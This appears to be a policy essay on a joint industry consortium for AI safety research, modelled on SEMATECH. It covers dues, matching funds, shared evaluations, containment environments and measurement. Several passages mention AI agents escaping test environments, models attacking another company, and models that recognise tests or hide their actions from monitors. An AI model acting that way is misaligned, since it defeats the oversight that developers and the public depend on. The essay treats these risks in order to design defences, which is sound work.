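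In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks between the companies until Washington provides better leadership. Critics on the right made similar accusations. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* expressed doubt that outside evaluators would be independent, noting that Anthropic had agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator.

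The developers reply that they are asking for rules that would bind them too. Amodei wrote in September that regulating every American frontier developer would work better than voluntary coordination because it would cover companies that refuse to cooperate. He proposed in a second essay in November that Congress bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards. Under his proposal, a regulator would set the levels, and states could impose stricter rules. OpenAI's leaders also called for common safety rules, arguing that a cautious company would otherwise lose out to careless competitors.

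This answers part of Gomez's charge, since a public agency would have the final say. It would also remove most of the antitrust problem. Felstead considers the cleanest solution to be a legal duty to stop, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. But a law can still favour the companies that helped to write it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that in October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting, and that one of its lobbyists promised to revise the bill.

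The cartel objection is much stronger against agreements to delay than against sharing information about threats. Developers can warn one another about stolen models or escaped agents without keeping any product from customers. A bill limited to information sharing and assistance would address the problem Meserole described and give Ferguson and Gomez less to object to.

### Anthropic's decision to wait

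On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values). If the company was not satisfied by January, it would wait longer, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety*.

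Anthropic needed no waiver for this, because Section 1 requires an agreement and the company decided alone. It also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and related work. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, it will not use that model for research on making its successors more capable. Smaller research projects continued during the delay.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks brings about as much improvement as 12 weeks did the year before.

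Outsiders cannot easily check what Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date and that the company alone decides when it is ready. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. This makes the delay more credible, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors, but it also means that part of the November announcement was not new. Evaluators working inside the company could confirm the dates without any agreement between competitors.

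Anthropic's shares rose by nearly 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day. The delay would cost Anthropic more if it extended it while its competitors kept training, and asking them to promise to wait would raise problems under the law on joint pauses.

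## Which features would carry over to joint AI safety research

Joint research carries less antitrust risk than an agreement to slow down, so rival developers could start it without waiting for Congress. At least one writer has already called for a consortium. In The Fulcrum's *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas writes, "We're in dire need of a SEMATECH for AI." He mainly means research on capabilities. His consortium would look for alternatives to large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, and help the United States keep pace with rival countries. It would also develop tests of what models can do, the one part of his agenda that clearly overlaps with safety research.

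Frazier wants the consortium to be narrow, share its results widely and close when its work is done. He does not say what AI developers would pay or what they would have to reveal. He also understates the cost of joining SEMATECH, giving Intel's dues as $17 million in total, whereas Irwin and Klenow put them at about $17 million a year.

Proposals for a large joint safety project have mostly looked to other models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) is named after the programme that built the atomic bomb. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" with its own engineers and computing power, modelled on the European particle physics laboratory CERN and the international fusion project ITER. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a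 stronger federal centre that would also fund safety research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a partnership of American and allied governments and companies. Because this partnership would attract participants with access to advanced AI chips, it would be at least partly a capability project.

These plans start from governments or international institutions, whereas chip makers founded SEMATECH themselves. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks the main obstacle to a "CERN for AI" is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries (*My recent lecture at Berkeley*). A SEMATECH for AI safety would need such a plan too. SEMATECH's rules are a good starting point because each had to be acceptable to competing companies.

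### Dues

SEMATECH charged each member 1 per cent of its chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of 15 per cent of the members' required total. Anthropic published the figures needed to calculate such a fee when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its filing shows third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI has not filed accounts, so the best figure is an unnamed source's $10 billion for the same quarter, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

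Multiplying each quarter by four gives these yearly dues:

| Company | Revenue at a yearly rate | 1 per cent of revenue | Dues if members must raise $100 million | Dues if members must raise $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $67.8 billion | $678 million | $15 million | $150 million |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | $400 million | $15 million | $150 million |

Under the formula, both companies would pay the same maximum fee of $15 million unless the members had to raise more than about $2.7 billion a year. They could easily afford it, since Anthropic took in that much about every two hours in the third quarter.

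If the members did set a budget large enough for revenue to matter, they would have to agree on how to measure revenue. SEMATECH used the previous year's sales. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). One per cent of revenue would be $332 million using the newer figure and $25 million using the older one.

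The companies also count revenue differently. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, explains that Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would owe $1 in dues and OpenAI might owe 80 cents. Dues for Google and Meta would be even harder to assess, because they build AI into products that earn money from advertising.

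The cap is a bigger problem, because it limits each company to 15 per cent of the private budget. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, could together pay only 45 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum could pay at most 90 per cent, so the consortium would need at least seven payers. With eight, it could lose one and still raise its full private budget.

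Three developers could set a higher cap on each member's share of the private budget, but it would have to be at least a third for them to raise the whole budget, and at least half for the other two to keep funding it if one left. SEMATECH's founders introduced the cap to stop one company from dominating, and a developer that paid half the private budget could dominate. It would be better to recruit seven or eight large companies and charge each the same fixed sum. Small developers and non-profit evaluators should pay much less than SEMATECH's $1 million minimum, which kept many small chip companies out.

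### Matching funds

The case for matching funds depends on how much of the benefit each developer keeps. Suppose each dollar of safety research saves each of three developers 60 cents in expected losses from accidents, lawsuits and interrupted work. A developer that paid for the research by itself would spend $1 to save 60 cents, even though the three together would save $1.80.

| Who pays for $1 of research | Cost to each payer | Saving to each payer | Net result for each payer |
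|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $1.00 | $0.60 | −$0.40 |
| Three developers, equally | $0.33 | $0.60 | +$0.27 |
| One developer, with a one-to-one government match | $0.50 | $0.60 | +$0.10 |
| Three developers, equally, with the same match | $0.17 | $0.60 | +$0.43 |

Without a government match or an agreement, no developer pays for the research. A one-to-one match cuts a developer's cost to 50 cents per dollar of research, so each developer gains by paying even if the others do nothing. But the developers could also solve the problem without public money by signing a binding agreement to share the cost.

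The match works less well for a project of fixed size. Suppose a secure test environment takes $10 million of research to build and would save each of three developers $6 million. The match cuts the cost to $5 million, so a developer that pays for it alone gains $1 million, while the other two gain $6 million each. Each developer would then prefer that another pay, so the consortium would still need binding dues.

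The result also depends on the 60-cent saving, which nobody has measured. At 40 cents, a developer would not pay for the research alone even with the match, though the three developers would gain from sharing the cost. At 30 cents, the three would together save only 90 cents per dollar spent, so they would have no reason to do the research without help. The public should still want it done if each dollar saved outsiders more than 10 cents. The case for a subsidy is strongest here, because many of the people an AI accident could hurt are not the developer's customers.

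SEMATECH's matched funding also depended on a government willing to spend $100 million a year. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so critics could easily call a grant to its consortium corporate welfare, as they did with PNGV. Natcast's members also learned how quickly a new administration can withdraw support. A one-to-one cash match therefore seems unlikely to carry over. Public money would probably achieve more at universities and independent evaluators, which cannot pay for large experiments themselves.

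### Which research to share

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) expects solutions to safety problems to reveal little about a company and give it little advantage, which would make them pre-competitive. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the narrower claim that "certain safety advances" offer little competitive edge. It compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share.

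Sharing some kinds of safety research can help a developer's competitors. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. This can make a model safer, but it also makes the model better at what customers want, so a developer that shared an improved version of the method would be helping its rivals' sales.

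In the example with three developers, each gains 27 cents from every dollar of shared research. If that research improved a rival's product enough to cost a developer 30 cents in lost profit, that developer would refuse to take part. The table sorts five kinds of research by this effect, starting with the smallest. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured the effect on sales.

| Research | How a shared result could improve a rival's product | What a contributor might reveal | Suitable for a consortium? |
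|---|---|---|---|
| Incident data | Hardly at all | Embarrassing failures and evidence for lawsuits | Yes, if reports are confidential |
| Secure test environments | Little from the barriers, more from realistic tasks inside them | How it runs its AI agents | Yes for the barriers |
| Evaluations | Somewhat, because a test of hacking also measures coding skill | Weaknesses, and sometimes knowledge about weapons | Yes, with hidden questions |
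| Interpretability | Moderately, because finding the cause of an error helps to fix it | Details of a model's internal workings | Yes for general methods |
| Training methods | A great deal | How it builds its products | Mostly no |

For secure environments, the consortium could share the barriers, such as software that stops an agent from reaching the internet, and let each developer supply its own tasks. Developers use realistic tasks to train agents as well as to test them, so a large shared collection could improve every member's products. The barriers give developers much less commercial benefit.

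Bucknall and colleagues warn that AI evaluations covering biological or chemical weapons can involve information that matters to national security. SEMATECH signed a $110 million agreement with Sandia, a federal weapons laboratory, in 1989, according to CSIS. A similar arrangement would let government specialists write and keep the most sensitive test questions, and share only the results with developers.

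SEMATECH's method of blind benchmarking would be useful for incident data. Members submitted about 50 measures of their factories' performance, and each could recognise its own figures but not anyone else's. One company discovered that it paid more for electricity than any other member and negotiated a lower price. AI developers could use the same method to compare how often their agents try to leave a test environment. But the figures stay anonymous only if the consortium has enough members. In a consortium of three, each developer would know which two rivals the other figures came from, and could probably guess which was whose.

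Bucknall and colleagues found that shared protocols and ways to verify what someone else is doing with AI were also particularly suitable for rival countries to work on together. Verification would suit rival companies too, because a tool that checks whether a data centre is training a new model does not improve any company's chatbot. There is some demand for verification inside the companies. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. They signed as individuals, so the statement does not show that their employers would pay for the work.

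### Starting with evaluators and security firms

SEMATECH's members found it easier to cooperate through their suppliers than directly. Frontier developers also share suppliers, including outside evaluators, security firms, and chip and cloud companies.

A consortium could begin by agreeing on what outside evaluators need. An evaluator may now have to adapt its software to each developer's systems and negotiate access separately. Developers could instead adopt one format for test results, one set of access terms and one list of the tools they most need. SEMATECH did something similar when it ranked 28 requested subsystems for a wafer-coating machine. It also set aside a third of its clean room for chip makers and suppliers to develop and test equipment together.

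The comparison with chip makers and their suppliers fails in one important way, because the public does not want an evaluator to please the developer whose model it is testing. An evaluator that depended on a consortium of developers for most of its income might hesitate to publish a bad result. The consortium would therefore need scientists from outside the member companies to choose the evaluators and control publication, as outside scientists do at the Health Effects Institute for research on pollution.

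Developers would also have to use the work they funded. SEMATECH could not make its members use the GCA lithography machines they had paid for. An AI safety consortium could reduce the risk of this happening by having each member promise in advance to run a new test on at least one of its own models.

Financial ties complicate the distinction between suppliers and competitors. Google develops its own frontier models, yet its stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the price Anthropic first sold its shares for. The AI chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom also bought shares. These companies would lose money if Anthropic had a serious accident, so they have a reason to share safety information with it. They may have less reason to help its competitors, which is an argument for contracts that give every member the same terms.

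SEMATECH's contract work with suppliers would be the easiest part to carry over to AI safety research. Evaluators and security firms already work with several AI developers, and a joint project could start with a written specification and a contract.

### Lent staff

Roughly 220 of SEMATECH's 650 to 700 early employees were on loan from its members, typically for 6 to 30 months. CSIS reports that these assignees did much of the important technical work and helped their companies adopt the results. Members lent good engineers partly to get full value from their dues.

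AI developers would risk more by lending staff than SEMATECH's members did. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Meta recruited an engineer from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million. A developer might worry that rivals would try to hire a leading researcher it lent. SEMATECH promised not to hire assignees without their employers' consent, but a wider promise among members not to recruit one another's staff could raise antitrust questions.

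Two years is also a long time in AI research. An engineer who returned after 30 months might find that colleagues had replaced most of the methods the engineer used before. Loans of three to six months, each tied to one project, would cost the company less and let researchers return before their knowledge was out of date. Shorter loans would also leave less time to build trust, which developed slowly at SEMATECH, though bringing the same people back for several projects could help.

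Staff loans work best if no single company's employees can take over the programme. Some of the employees assigned to SEMATECH promoted favourite projects from their own companies, and the consortium had to create an investment council to control spending. In an AI consortium with only three or four developers, two companies' employees could easily form a majority, so it would need independent managers from the beginning.

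### Shared facilities and unreleased models

SEMATECH needed a building because chip-making machines are large and require very clean air. An AI consortium would mainly need computing power and secure connections. Poster and colleagues suggest in their plan for a research consortium on ultraviolet disinfection that several laboratories could work together without sharing a site. Felstead's list of possible joint projects includes shared computing power, which would let smaller developers run tests they could not otherwise afford.

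Letting outsiders study a model before its release would be harder. AT&T could lend SEMATECH a production process and still withhold the detailed data from other members. But a developer that handed over its model's weights would give away most of the product, because the weights are the numbers the model learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

The consortium could leave the weights where they are and bring its research to them:

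- Researchers could send questions and tasks to the model while it ran on the developer's own computers. This would be enough for most evaluations, but not for interpretability, which requires access to the model's internal calculations.
- A few researchers could study those calculations at a secure site that the developer controlled, taking away only their conclusions.
- The developer could run the consortium's tests itself while an independent evaluator watched.

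Felstead also suggests that developers jointly build models specifically for safety research. Every member could inspect such a model freely, and its theft would do less damage than that of a commercial model. SEMATECH took a comparable shortcut when it switched from testing each new machine in a complete production line to testing the machine separately and simulating the rest of the line. This gave equally accurate results 25 per cent faster.

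The shortcut may be less reliable for AI. A monitor that catches a weak model misbehaving could miss a stronger one that recognises the test or hides its actions better. Developers would therefore have to repeat important experiments on their latest models and tell the consortium whether they got the same results.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that someone could also hide a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure to gain secret access. If every developer used the same secure test environment, one backdoor could expose them all. Members could reduce the risk by letting each company inspect the code and by having an outside security firm attack the system before anyone used it.

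A neutral facility is worth copying for joint tools and research models, but unreleased weights should stay with the companies that trained them until outside security is at least as good as the companies' own.

### Who gets the results, and when

The head start SEMATECH gave its members cost other chip makers some profit, but a delay in sharing safety results could hurt people who have no part in the competition. If a consortium kept a better containment method from non-members for a year, companies like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's escaped models attacked, would bear part of the risk. The members would also lose some of the benefit, because an accident at any large developer could lead to lawsuits or new rules for the whole industry.

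Early access is therefore a poor reward for joining. But members would still choose the research, and the engineers they sent would understand the results sooner than people who only read the report. These advantages may justify $15 million for a company with billions in revenue.

The consortium should nevertheless withhold some details temporarily. A report on a new way around a model's safeguards could help attackers before developers have fixed the problem. Test questions should be withheld longer because developers could train their models on the answers. Non-members should be able to get the warning or take the test at the same time as members.

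### Leaving the consortium

An AI consortium with fewer members than SEMATECH would need SEMATECH's four-year commitment and two-year notice period even more, because each departure would remove a larger share of its money and staff.

Long notice periods could be harder to enforce in AI because a developer might merge with another company or run short of cash over two years. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the iXBT article. The safest solution is to collect the money early. Each developer could place four years of dues, or $60 million at $15 million a year, in an account that only the consortium controlled. If the government contributes, it should also pay in advance.

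A developer should be able to withdraw an unreleased model from a joint study immediately if it finds a security problem, but it should not get its dues back. Members could then protect their products without halting the whole programme.

### Foreign members

SEMATECH excluded foreign companies because its purpose was to help American ones compete with them. Flamm and Wang note that its members reportedly always accounted for at least three-quarters of American chip sales before it expanded abroad. It could therefore reach most of the industry it was meant to help.

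A safety consortium has a different purpose from SEMATECH's. Americans would still be at risk if a foreign developer lost control of a model, and they would benefit if that developer used better safeguards. An exclusively American consortium would also strengthen the charge by Cohere, the Canadian developer, that the consortium is a cartel.

The risks of sharing vary with the subject. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both countries benefited from preventing accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Containment software and incident reports could meet both conditions, but detailed research on whether models can help make weapons probably could not.

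An AI consortium should therefore not adopt SEMATECH's rule excluding companies by nationality. It could offer full membership to developers in allied countries from the start, and work with Chinese developers on verification and a few other subjects where the results reveal little about anyone's models.

### Speed

SEMATECH opened its factory 26 months after chip makers set up a task force to plan it, and took several more years to settle on a programme that most of its members valued. An AI consortium moving at this pace could spend its first budget on tests for models no longer in use. A consortium modelled on a large scientific project may be even slower. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies are on track to overtake it.

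SEMATECH's ability to change its plans is a more useful precedent for joint AI safety research than its timetable. Soon after it started, SEMATECH cut its planned workforce from 750 to 650 to free money for research, and it dropped a plan to build new clean rooms for each generation of technology. CSIS argues that if the government had used a contract with fixed goals instead of grants, the consortium would probably have broken up.

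An AI consortium should copy that freedom to change projects and use it more often. It could fund projects for three to six months, stop those that no longer matter and avoid spending much on permanent buildings. Frequent changes are easier with software, because members can install an improved test in days, while a chip maker may need months to install a new machine.

### A target that members can measure

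SEMATECH set its goals in microns, so anyone with the right instruments could check whether it had made a chip with lines 0.35 microns wide. Narrower lines generally meant a better chip. Agreement on this measure also made the industry's roadmaps possible. Chip makers held workshops before SEMATECH was founded and during its first year to decide which technologies they would need and when.

AI developers have no comparable measure of safety. Poster and colleagues describe a similar gap in ultraviolet disinfection, where hospitals cannot easily compare devices because companies lack standard tests. They argue that no single company can fill such a gap for an industry. This makes measurement a good first project for a consortium.

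Developers could begin with narrow targets. For example, they could agree on a set of tasks and count how often an agent escapes from its test environment. If it never escapes in n independent runs, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. It would take 30,000 runs without an escape to show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. Even then, a developer that ran a million similar tasks a day could have up to 100 escapes a day.

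A safety test's result would apply only to tasks like those in the test. An agent might also behave better when it detects a test, and a developer could train its model to pass without making it safer elsewhere. PNGV's partners had a precise target of 80 miles per gallon but designed cars that they could not sell at a reasonable price. A safety consortium should therefore replace its tests regularly and compare the results with real incidents.

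A roadmap could still be useful if it tied safeguards to what models can do instead of to calendar dates. Chip makers could predict roughly when they would need narrower circuit lines, but AI developers are often surprised by when a new capability appears. They could agree, for instance, that a containment system must pass a certain test before they use it to hold any agent that can break into well-defended networks. The requirement would then apply whenever such agents arrived, even if that was two years earlier than expected.
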